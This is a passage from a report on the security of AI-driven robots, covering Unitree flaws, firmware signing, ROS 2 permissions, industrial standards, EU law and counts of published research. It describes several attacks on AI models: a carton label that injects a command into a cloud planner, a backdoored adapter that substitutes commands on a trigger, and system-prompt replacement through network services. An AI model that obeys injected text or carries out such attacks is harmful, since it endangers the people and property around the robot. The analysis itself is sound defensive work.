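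The second attack began over Bluetooth, and it shows that separate keys for each robot are not enough. To get past a G1's set-up protection, an attacker needed that robot's key material. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that Unitree's cloud service would release it to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, although he tested this on only two robots in one room.

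Unitree handled this report much better than it handled UniPwn. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company added the missing ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and that he described the collaboration as close to ideal. A change to the cloud service protects every robot at once, but a firmware flaw remains in each robot until its owner installs an update. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that firmware released on 1 September blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked this himself.

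### Weaknesses, incidents and damage

Huang and colleagues base their claim about the dominant risks on one product and on a count of its weaknesses. Risk also depends on how often attackers succeed and how much harm they do:

risk = Σ fᵢ × dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of successful attacks per year through weakness i, and dᵢ is the average damage from each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the nine platform weaknesses leads to one successful attack a year with a damage of 100, for a total of 900. If people misuse the language model 500 times a year with an average damage of 1, the model accounts for 500. If the model's mistakes also cause unwanted movements and the average damage rises to 2, the model accounts for 1,000 and becomes the larger risk. The Go2 study measures neither f nor d.

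The count also depends on where researchers look. Huang and colleagues tested the language model in one way and the rest of the system in many. The TARS tests were designed to find unrequested movements, and all the failures counted were in language models or the modules that interpret their replies. Neither count shows which part of a robot is more dangerous.

Other products at least suggest that the Go2's problems are common. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the main figures from its first analysis:

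- An attacker could use 897 of 1,134 flaws (79%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required touching the hardware.
- Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65%) needed neither a login nor any action by the user.
- Only 127 of those 255 (50%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software.
- The group judged that 81 of the 255 (32%) could seriously affect physical safety.

These are counts of flaws, not attacks. Vulnerability databases also mainly record faults in particular versions of software, so they probably miss many jailbreaks and misleading signs. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET likewise says in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* that the machine itself is rarely the point of entry. He points instead to stolen passwords, cloud services and update channels. This is an expert's opinion rather than a count of incidents,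 and ESET sells protection for such systems.

There are too few public incidents to settle the question. In *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici wrote in 2025 that they knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids. The attacks on the G1 and H1 since then were researchers' demonstrations. According to Pandaily, Unitree did report one intrusion, in which hackers obtained management keys for a cloud service used by its discontinued Go1 robot dog.

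In February 2026, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally carried out the largest known takeover of household robots. While building his own remote control for a DJI robot vacuum, he gained access to about 6,700 of them around the world and could control them and see their live video and floor plans, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. The cause was weak access control on DJI's servers. Azdoufal reported the problem, and DJI released updates.

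The strongest support for Huang and colleagues' claim is the damage a single attack can do. Someone who jailbreaks a robot's language model can use only the actions that the model can command, usually on one robot at a time. An attacker with root access can use all the robot's functions, spy through its cameras and replace the model. A flaw in a cloud service can expose thousands of robots at once. No one yet knows which kind of attack happens more often or causes more harm overall, and the answer may change as language models gain more control over movement.

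### Keys, commands and firmware

When every robot has the same key, someone who extracts it from one app or robot can attack them all. With a separate key Kᵢ for each robot i, stored in protected hardware, the same work exposes one robot. The fixed first exchange also needs to give way to a challenge that changes each time:

1. The robot sends the app a random number r.
2. The app returns t = MAC(Kᵢ, r). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short code that only someone with the key can calculate.
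3. The robot calculates the same code and compares the two.

An attacker who records t can't use it later, because the next connection has a different r. The app should challenge the robot in the same way, so that it doesn't send the owner's Wi-Fi password to an impostor.

Each motion command needs similar protection:

t = MAC(Kₛ, n ‖ c)

Kₛ is a temporary key for the session, c is the command, n is a counter, and ‖ means the software joins the two before calculating the code. The robot accepts a command only if the code is correct and n is higher than in the last command it accepted. If it has just accepted command 41, it rejects a recorded copy of command 41. This check alone would not fix the Go2's seventh weakness, because the Unitree app would add a valid code to another app's command. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend removing the forwarding service or making it check the sender.

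A manufacturer can protect firmware by signing each version with a secret private key. The robot holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so an attacker who copies everything on the robot still can't sign an altered version. Encryption doesn't provide this protection if the attacker can obtain the key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes this problem in Unitree's updates. Attackers could access the key material protecting the updates, so a robot might trust altered firmware. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products in February 2026.

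The robot also has to check the signature every time it starts (secure boot). Otherwise, someone could use the hardware port to write altered firmware directly to the robot's storage, without going through an update. Huang and colleagues add a rule against installing older versions, because old firmware has a valid signature and may contain flaws that have since been fixed.

Signed firmware can still have flaws. UniPwn worked on Unitree's own firmware, which would have passed any signature check. Signing also makes owners more dependent on the manufacturer. If the company takes years to fix a flaw, owners of a locked robot can't follow Mayoral-Vilches's advice and secure it themselves. A manufacturer could let verified owners install their own signing key, but then the robot's security would depend on how owners are verified.

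### Changing owners

The Go2's cloud service assigns an unclaimed robot to the first account that completes the set-up, so an attacker nearby can claim a new or reset robot before the buyer does. Because the service does not require a secret that only that robot has, an attacker who has captured the set-up messages can also claim the robot later from somewhere else.

Huang and colleagues recommend that the robot prove its identity with a secret stored in its hardware and that the owner prove ownership cryptographically. In a secure sale, the seller could then release the robot from their account, the robot would confirm the release, and the buyer would claim it with a single-use code while pressing a button on the robot. Requiring the button press would prevent remote claims, but not claims by someone near the robot.

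The difficult case is an owner who has lost their phone and password, or a buyer whose seller has disappeared. The robot becomes useless to them without a recovery procedure, but an attacker might exploit that procedure by convincing customer support that they are the owner. A delay and a warning to the current owner would make this harder, but would also inconvenience honest buyers.

### ROS 2 access control

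Safeguards at the edge of the robot don't control what its components can do to one another. In ROS 2, developers can give each component a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the message channels it may use. For example, they can allow the camera software to send images but not motion commands. An attacker who takes over the camera software then can't use its certificate to drive the robot directly.

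These features are optional, and developers have to switch them on and write suitable permissions. Permissions that let every component use every channel would pass all the checks and restrict nothing. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* describes an older case, in which mobile robots from the company Mobile Industrial Robots exposed their internal messages on every network connection. The robots ran ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2, and the record attributes the exposure to bad configuration. Combined with another flaw, the exposure let an attacker take control of the robots over Wi-Fi.

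A bridge between networks can also undermine good permissions. One component of the G1 took messages from the robot's live connection and passed them to the middleware without requiring a login. If such a bridge has a valid certificate and broad permissions, ROS 2 will accept everything it forwards, including an attacker's commands. The bridge therefore needs to authenticate outside senders and forward only the kinds of messages each is allowed to send.

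### The robot software supply chain

An attacker can also compromise a robot's software before it reaches the robot, as with the tampered copy of the SROS2 security tools that Gong and colleagues mention. SROS2 creates the keys and permissions that the other protections depend on. A malicious copy could leak the keys or loosen the permissions while the robot still appeared secure. Signed packages help only if the signer's computers are secure.

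Popular software can spread accidental flaws in the same way. LeRobot is an open-source framework from Hugging Face for collecting robot data, training models and running them on hardware. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in one of its functions that let anyone with network access run programs on a computer using that function, without logging in. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026) rates the flaw's severity between 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10, depending on the scoring method. The affected component can run the model that controls a robot's joints, so an attacker could change the motor commands without altering the model's training. At the start of June, the developers had written a fix but had not included it in a stable release.

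LeRobot's technical lead, Steven Palma, acknowledged that the project had put research ahead of security. That is understandable for a laboratory tool, but a company that builds a product on it also gets its flaws. Manufacturers therefore need a list of the outside software in each robot, so they know which robots to update when someone reports a flaw. The list should also include trained models, since a checkpoint can contain a backdoor.

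### What authentication cannot show

Neither authentication nor authorisation shows that a component is working for its owner. If an attacker controls a planner that holds a valid key, every command the planner sends has a correct authentication code.

Shark's robot vacuums are a real example of genuine credentials with too much power. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate, but a researcher found that someone with one vacuum's certificate could command others in the same cloud region, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. On some models, the certificate also gave access to the live camera and the map of the home. The researcher tested this on two of his own vacuums. The company fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had used it. Narrower permissions would have limited a stolen certificate to the vacuum it came from. But even narrow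 permissions can't stop a component from reporting false information as part of its own job, like the malicious object tracker in the earlier example of a robot that follows a person.

Some computers can also prove which software they are running through remote attestation. A protected chip records a digital fingerprint of each program as it starts and signs the result, which another computer compares with the expected value. This would detect altered firmware on a Go2, but not an attacker who took over genuine software after it started, as UniPwn and the LeRobot flaw allowed.

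Designers therefore have to assume that an authenticated component may be compromised and limit what it can do. Janosik recommends keeping emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits under fixed rules that the AI can't override. To withstand an attacker with root access, those rules also need to run on a separate controller whose firmware the main computer can't change. Laflamme warned that someone with root access to the G1, which weighs about 40 kilograms, could switch off its collision detection. A separate controller could keep that protection working, but it would not stop an attacker from walking the robot out of the building at a safe speed.

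## Security zones in industrial standards and European law

Factories had to plan for compromised components long before robots ran on language models. Many use IEC 62443, a series of industrial automation security standards that engineers can also apply to robot cells. Engineers following these standards divide an installation into zones so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the rest. European law is now making some similar protections compulsory for machines and connected products.

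### Zones, conduits and security levels

The IEC (International Electrotechnical Commission) describes a zone as a set of assets grouped by risk, and conduits as the channels through which zones communicate. Trend Micro, a security company, explains that the assets in a zone share the same security requirements. A robot arm, its controller and its cameras might form one zone. Each zone has a rating for how much protection it needs, unlike a trust boundary in a data flow diagram.

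Part 3-2 of the series, published in the United States by ISA (2020), sets out the order of work. The owner defines the system, divides it into zones and conduits, assesses the risk to each, sets a target security level for each, and documents the requirements. The levels describe the attacker that the protection should withstand:

- **Level 1:** casual or accidental misuse
- **Level 2:** a deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills
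- **Level 3:** a sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems
- **Level 4:** a sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation

Each zone or conduit has three such ratings. The target level (SL-T) is the protection the zone or conduit needs, the capability level (SL-C) is what its components can provide when configured properly, and the achieved level (SL-A) is what they provide as installed.

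Engineers rate seven kinds of protection separately: identification and authentication, control of permissions, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to incidents, and availability. For each kind i, the gap is:

gapᵢ = SL-Tᵢ − SL-Aᵢ

A positive gap means a safeguard of that kind is missing or too weak. The capability level then helps show whether the owner can fix the problem by changing settings or needs more equipment.

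### A robot cell, a fleet server and a cloud model

Suppose a robot arm packs cartons in a warehouse. A fleet server assigns its work, and a language model on another company's servers plans each task. The table gives invented levels for one kind of protection in each zone and conduit.

| Zone or conduit | Kind of protection | Target | Capability | Achieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cell | System integrity | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
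| Fleet server | Identification and authentication | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cloud model | Identification and authentication | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cell–server conduit | System integrity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Server–cloud conduit | System integrity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The fleet server has the largest gap because the staff share one password. This gap is also the easiest to close, since the server already supports individual logins with a second proof of identity, which only need to be switched on.

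The robot cell's old controller can't verify firmware well enough to reach security level 3, and changing its settings won't fix that. The owner can replace the controller or add what Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* calls a compensating security measure. Here, that might be a locked cabinet and a gateway that verifies every update before it reaches the controller.

After the owner has closed both gaps, a carton arrives with printed text saying that all cartons of this type go to the reject line. The camera sends its picture over the protected conduits to the model, which treats the text as an order and returns a plan to divert the goods. The server authenticates the reply, and the arm carries out the plan. All the gaps are still zero because every message came from an authorised sender and arrived unaltered.

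The cloud model's plans determine what the arm does, even though the model can reach the arm only through the server. That indirect connection may have made the model's lower target look reasonable. The scale is also a poor fit for this attack because it ranks attackers by skill and resources, and printing a line of text on a carton takes very little of either.

A more relevant requirement, in part 3-3 of the series, is that a control system must validate the syntax and content of inputs that affect its actions. The system can check that an oven temperature is within a permitted range, but a sentence has no such range. The server would need something more definite to check, such as the typed commands or signed mission described earlier.

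The standards allow such a check. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* notes that the series does not prescribe an exact method of risk assessment. An owner can therefore list prompt injection as a risk and put a plan check on the conduit from the cloud model. But an owner who doesn't know about prompt injection could reach every target level without discovering that the check is missing.

### Cybersecurity in ISO 10218:2025

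ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers robot applications and cells. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects robot safety.

That scope covers an attack that raises the arm's speed limit or disables a protective stop, but not theft of the camera's images. It covers the false line on the carton only if diverting the goods could hurt someone. The standard applies to the robot and its cell and has no specific requirements for how a foundation model should treat instructions.

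### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most machines sold in the EU, including industrial robots. Exceptions include many household appliances, road vehicles, and machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories.

Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, "Protection against corruption", contains these requirements:

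- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate change to its software or configuration.

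Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where the risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard, so the ground robot described earlier would need a fail-safe such as its proposed timer. The control system must log interventions and new versions of safety software, and keep those records for five years.

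These rules would apply to faults like the Go2's open firmware port if an attacker could use them to injure someone. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. An attacker who makes a stolen robot walk slowly out of a building may not create a hazard under this definition.

Under the rule that most directly concerns a model's behaviour, control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. This limit resembles the hospital robot's signed mission, but the regulation does not require an operator to authorise each job. If the manufacturer defines the task as delivering packages within the hospital, a delivery to the wrong nurse station is still within that task.

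It is also unclear which models are "self-evolving". A VLA learns its behaviour from data, but its weights may never change after the robot is sold. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that manufacturers' associations complained about the same wording in another part of the regulation. That part requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

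A machine-learning model that detects people and stops the arm could need this assessment. A model that only plans how to pack cartons probably would not, because its purpose is not to reduce a risk. The strictest procedure may therefore apply to an AI safeguard but not to the planner that an attacker is trying to manipulate.

### The dispute over the January 2027 date

As of 6 December 2026, manufacturers do not yet have to meet these cybersecurity requirements, which apply from 20 January 2027. The rules on notified bodies have applied since January 2024, and EU countries have had to set penalties since 20 October 2026. The requirements were originally due to apply from 14 January 2027, but a correction published in July 2023 changed the date. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, which cites Cyprus's labour inspectorate, still gives the earlier date.

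Manufacturers have asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) proposes postponing the cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. Its main arguments are that the technical standards will arrive too late and that companies would have to redesign products twice. According to IBF Solutions, the associations put the cost at more than €1 million for each platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that the dangers of remote access to machines were already well known, and that companies still unprepared would not use extra time to prepare.

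The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, record that no delay was expected. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later changed the rules on AI in machinery but left the January date in place. The machinery article in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), a text agreed in June, mainly concerns digital paperwork and sets no new date.

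### AI requirements for machines by 2028

The EU's AI Act sets broader requirements for high-risk AI systems, including rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. These rules would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), instead requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

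Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) calls the interval a "two-year limbo". It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake, leaving no record to explain the failure. Until the Commission acts, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but Social Europe argues that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

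The criticism is partly right. The Machinery Regulation will address some of these issues from January, including logs of safety-related decisions by self-evolving systems, but it has no equivalent to the AI Act's rules on training data. Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope did not by itself cause the wait until 2028, because the same law also postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for other products to 2 August 2028.

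Even the new requirements may not cover every robot planner. They will apply to high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine. The Digital Omnibus explains that an AI system intended solely for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. A warehouse company's packing planner could therefore fall outside the requirements, unless regulators treat the whole robot as an AI system.

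### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. These can include a robot, its firmware and its phone app. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the act also covers flaws that pose no physical danger, such as one that exposes a robot's camera images. Companies outside the EU must comply if they sell their products there.

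Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027, according to the legal text in Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that reporting began on schedule.

Manufacturers now have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

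1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. A final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the fuller notification.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports.

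The EU Cyber Resilience Act would not necessarily have forced Unitree to report UniPwn. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence of malicious use, and that flaws found through good-faith research generally don't need a report. A manufacturer warned by a researcher can therefore stay silent as long as it knows of no attack.

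From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, design products to meet the Act's security requirements, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a support period. A company could then no longer leave a known flaw unfixed for years in a robot it still supports. Robots on the market before then will be exempt from these wider duties unless someone substantially modifies them.

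Whether the Act covers a cloud model depends on who is responsible for the model's design. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) explains that a product includes remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design. A planning model that a robot company develops and runs on its own servers would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model rented from another company might not, even if it makes all the robot's plans.

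The Act's security requirements include protecting data, commands and programs from changes that the user has not authorised. This clearly covers a command forged on the network. It is harder to apply to the carton label, because the model produces the wrong command from genuine camera data, without anyone changing a command. The Act has no specific rule on which text a foundation model may treat as an instruction.

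The table shows which part of a robot each standard or law covers.

| Standard or law | Layer it covers | Foundation model's behaviour | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Industrial networks, controllers and accounts | No specific rule | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and cells, where security affects safety | No specific rule | Voluntary standard |
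| Machinery Regulation | Safety-critical software, data, connections and control systems | Task and movement limits for self-evolving systems | Main duties start on 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products and the manufacturer's remote processing | No specific rule | Reporting applies; most other duties start on 11 December 2027 |
| Planned AI requirements for machinery | High-risk AI | Expected to cover robustness and attacks on models | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |

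### Standards in preparation

The most urgent new standard is EN 50742, which will explain how to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on protection against corruption. It is meant to become a harmonised standard, so once the EU lists it in its Official Journal, manufacturers that follow it can presume that their machines meet the requirements it covers. The April minutes give October 2026 as the target for publication, with efforts to have it listed before January.

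Manufacturers still have to comply when there is no listed standard. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology. For some machines and safety components, manufacturers without such a standard must also pay a notified body to assess the product, because they can do this themselves only if they fully apply standards covering all the relevant requirements.

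EN 50742 will mainly strengthen platform security, for example by making it harder to replace a robot's firmware or change its speed limit.

Standards work on humanoids has concentrated on stability. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. An IEEE study group recommended standards for humanoid classification, stability and interaction with people. Stability also matters for security because a forced stop can topple a walking robot, but good balance doesn't prevent a robot from following an instruction printed on a carton.

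The Commission's planned AI requirements are more likely to address that weakness because they have to reflect the AI Act's rules on attacks against models. A useful requirement for the packing robot would be AuthGuard-R's rule that text read by a camera cannot change the task. A test laboratory could check this by showing the robot false labels and recording whether its task changes.

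## Counts of where published attacks and defences fall

Published research gives a rough idea of which attacks on robots people study and where they try to stop them. A survey by Liu and colleagues covers 58 attack records and 61 defence records for robots that run on foundation models, up to 15 August 2026. A record is a paper or a method from one, so a paper that presents both an attack and a defence can appear in both sets.

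### Twelve attack surfaces

Liu and colleagues labelled each record with one or more of twelve attack surfaces, the parts of the system an attacker can act on. The labels cover the entry boundary and the components that the attack reaches later. RoboPAIR, for example, counts under user instructions, task planning and the action interface, because its wording changes the plan and then the commands. Attacks and defences both average about 2.6 labels per record.

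| Attack surface | Attacks | Defences | Defences per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and supply chain | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 | 0.53 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Signs and other meaningful content in the surroundings | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 | 0.69 |
| World state | 4 | 8 | 2.00 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |
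| Task planning | 17 | 22 | 1.29 |
| Action interface | 29 | 46 | 1.59 |
| Middleware and networks | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 | 3.60 |

Execution control covers the movement itself, including stopping and freezing. Three quarters of the 61 defence records are labelled "action interface", but only two cover middleware and networks.

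### Working out the ratios

The last column divides one raw count by the other. For the action interface:

46 / 29 = 1.59

The two sets differ in size, however, so a surface with an equal share of both would not score exactly 1. Dividing the shares corrects for this:

(46/61) / (29/58) = 0.754 / 0.500 = 1.51

For middleware and networks, the raw ratio is 2/6 = 0.33, and the ratio of shares is (2/61) / (6/58) = 0.32. Using shares instead of raw counts lowers the ratio in every row by about 5% and leaves the order of the rows unchanged. The difference would be much larger if one set were twice as large as the other.

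Small counts are a bigger problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes a similar count of 116 papers on software agents and reports that no cell in its grid is reliable to better than plus or minus one. If the same margin applied here, the middleware ratio could range from 0.14 (1/7) to 0.60 (3/5), while the action interface ratio would stay between 1.50 and 1.68.

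### Where the attacks enter

The action interface and sensors tie for the most attacks, at 29 each, but few of the action-interface attacks begin at that interface. In the survey's coding tables, all 29 also have at least one other label. Fifteen have the sensor label, which usually means that someone altered what the robot's camera recorded, and this changed the robot's movements.

The tables do not mark which label is the entry boundary. Taking the first label listed for each attack as a rough guide gives this recount:

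- sensors: 14
- model, training data and supply chain: 14
- user instructions: 13
- signs and other content in the surroundings: 6
- middleware and networks: 4
- communication between robots: 3
- context and memory: 2
- internal reasoning: 2

No attack has world state, task planning, the action interface or execution control as its first label. The recount probably favours early surfaces, because the labels mostly follow the order of the robot's control loop. Even so, it suggests that published attacks mainly enter through the model's inputs and training, while most defences cover the commands the model outputs.

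The defence labels also need careful reading, because a defence can protect a surface without being placed there. At least a dozen of the 46 action interface defences, including SafeVLA, are ways of training or merging models. They change which commands the model produces but do not check commands before the robot carries them out.

Another seven detect, explain or correct failed tasks, such as a dropped object. By Saltzer and Schroeder's standard, these may be safety features rather than protection against attackers. Liu and colleagues also classed 22 of the 61 defence records as adjacent to their subject, compared with three of the 58 attack records. Including this loosely related work may have raised the ratios for surfaces where general robotics research is common.

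### What a high or low ratio shows

A high ratio shows that a label appears on more defence records than attack records. It doesn't show that the defences work, or that one defence is available for each attack. Execution control has the highest ratio, 3.60, partly because a filter near the motors is useful against attacks that entered almost anywhere. The ratio compares its 18 defences with only the five attacks labelled "execution control", which leaves out most of the attacks such a filter might stop.

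The ratio of 2.00 for world state is even more misleading. RoboGuard is labelled "world state" because it relies on the robot's map, but a false map can defeat it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that plan checks and collision avoidance may protect the world state only indirectly, and that researchers use the world state for safety decisions more often than they study how someone could corrupt it.

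A low ratio can mean that researchers have neglected a surface, or that suitable defences already exist elsewhere. Ordinary computer security has well-established methods for authenticating messages and encrypting connections, and a survey of foundation-model robots would leave most of that work out. The middleware row is therefore a poor guide to whether an engineer could find a suitable defence. Context and memory is one of the least studied surfaces in the survey, and its ratio of 1.00 comes from only two attacks and two defences.

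### The four-layer review

Gong and colleagues published a broader review in June 2026 that covers privacy as well as security. They started with 290 candidate papers, kept 96, and sorted them into four layers: the foundation model; the robot's own perception and control system; the supporting ecosystem of networks, suppliers and other robots; and governance. They assigned each paper only to the layer where the risk or safeguard originates.

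The review lists 25 studies of security risks at the model layer and seven of defences. Six of the defences harden the model before use, for example by training it on altered inputs or merging several versions of it. All six require full access to the model or its training. Inside the robot, most of the defences are runtime guardrails. The review cites ten, which diagnose failures, constrain plans or correct actions, but only one method for hardening middleware.

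These results seem to differ from the August count, in which defences cluster at the action end. Much of the difference comes from the labels. Liu and colleagues' survey includes at least five of the seven model-layer defences, and they label all five as action interface. Engineers who retrain a VLA to move more reliably change the model to improve its action output, so the method can go under either label, depending on whether defences are sorted by what engineers change or by which output improves.

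### Stopping the harm and leaving the cause

Gong and colleagues argue that defences often act where harm appears and leave its cause in place. For example, an action filter leaves a poisoned VLA unchanged, and a movement monitor cannot restore a compromised planner or fix an outside service that keeps sending bad commands.

In one example from the review, Xie and Wei-Kocsis studied a backdoor in an adapter, a small add-on that changes a language model's behaviour. The backdoor replaced the robot's commands when a trigger appeared. As a defence, they had a second language model compare each command with the user's request and flag any mismatch. This reduced the number of substituted commands but added a substantial delay. The poisoned adapter remained in the robot, so the owner was protected only if the second model caught every substitution.

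Late defences also don't help against harm that occurs before the robot moves. For example, stopping the arm will not recover camera images that an attacker has already copied.

Late defences still limit the damage until the owner finds the cause, but someone has to treat a blocked movement as a reason to look for that cause. A filter that silently corrects every bad command can hide the fault from the owner, so it should record its corrections and report repeated ones.

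Neither review shows how often this happens in practice. A paper about a movement filter describes one component, and a company that installs the filter may also inspect its models and suppliers.

### The complaint about prompts and alignment

In the August count, only eight of the 61 defence records cover user instructions, while 46 cover the action interface. This seems to conflict with a common complaint, made by Huang and colleagues in their Go2 study, that security discussions about embodied AI focus overwhelmingly on threats to the model, such as jailbreaks, and overlook the surrounding system.

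Part of the explanation is that Huang and colleagues' complaint was about the discussion of threats, whereas the cluster at the action end of the count consists of published defences. Feng and colleagues make a related criticism of industry, which they say concentrates on accuracy and cost and often adds security as an afterthought. Both criticisms are compatible with there being many academic papers on action filters.

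The attack records partly support the complaint. Of the 58 attacks, 48 are not labelled as involving middleware or communication between robots. Most of those 48 are attempts to mislead or corrupt a model, though often through images or training data instead of prompts.

The emphasis on user instructions has also declined. All five attack records from 2024 have that label, compared with five of 21 from 2025 and five of 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026. The complaint about prompts therefore fits early research better than recent research.

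*Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) identifies a gap in studies such as RoboPAIR and BadRobot, which consider only attacks through speech, vision or ROS messages and leave out the network services that configure the robot. Someone who reaches such a service might replace the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, before any user speaks. A filter on user requests would not detect the change, and alignment that protects the system prompt from users would protect the attacker's version.

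### What deployed robots contain

Public evidence about the safeguards in products is thin, but some commercial robots have safeguards on the language side. Huang and colleagues studied four commercial robots and found that the Booster K1 usually ignored meaningless prompts. This behaviour suggests that it filters requests before acting. The Go2's confirmation step before jumps is another language-side safeguard.

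There is more evidence about the phone apps that control robots. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications*, scanned 507 Android apps used with drones, cleaning robots, industrial robots, wearable devices and similar products. They looked for five kinds of mistake, including outdated algorithms, secret keys stored in the app, and connections without proper encryption. The scan produced 12,975 findings. Analysts checked 244 by hand and confirmed 197 (81%).

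If that rate held for all the findings, about 10,500 would be real. A small group of apps accounted for a disproportionate share of the findings, so the average of 26 per app is a poor guide to a typical app. Apps for drones and educational robots often used unprotected connections, while apps for cleaning and service robots more often used weak algorithms.

Li and colleagues link these mistakes to the way people use robots. A drone may have to work offline, where the usual identity checks are harder, so developers store a fixed key in the app. Encryption can delay live video and steering, so some developers leave it out. Others inherit old code from suppliers. One app for a robot arm sent commands unencrypted, so an attacker on the same network could have changed them. That attack would bypass the arm's language model, if it had one, and any filter on its prompts.

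The scan measured flaws in one kind of safeguard. It did not test whether each flaw was exploitable, and it gives no information about plan checks or action filters inside the robots.

Surve and colleagues compared 39 known attacks with 35 defences, weighted the attacks by risk, and scored three humanoids (Pepper, the Unitree G1 EDU and Digit). The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%, so protection seems to differ widely between products. However, the scoring depends on published attacks, so a robot loses no points for a weakness nobody has written about.

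### How the choice of papers changes the result

Surve and colleagues' collection also shows how much a count depends on its search terms. They searched for security research on humanoid, social and service robots from 2015 to 2025 and kept 89 papers. Middleware was among the most studied subjects. About a third of the papers, covering both attacks and defences, dealt with ROS or DDS, the messaging standard that ROS 2 commonly uses. In Liu and colleagues' survey, middleware is among the least studied subjects, and together with networks it accounts for 10% of attack records and 3% of defence records. The difference arises mainly because Liu and colleagues limited how much conventional robot security they included.

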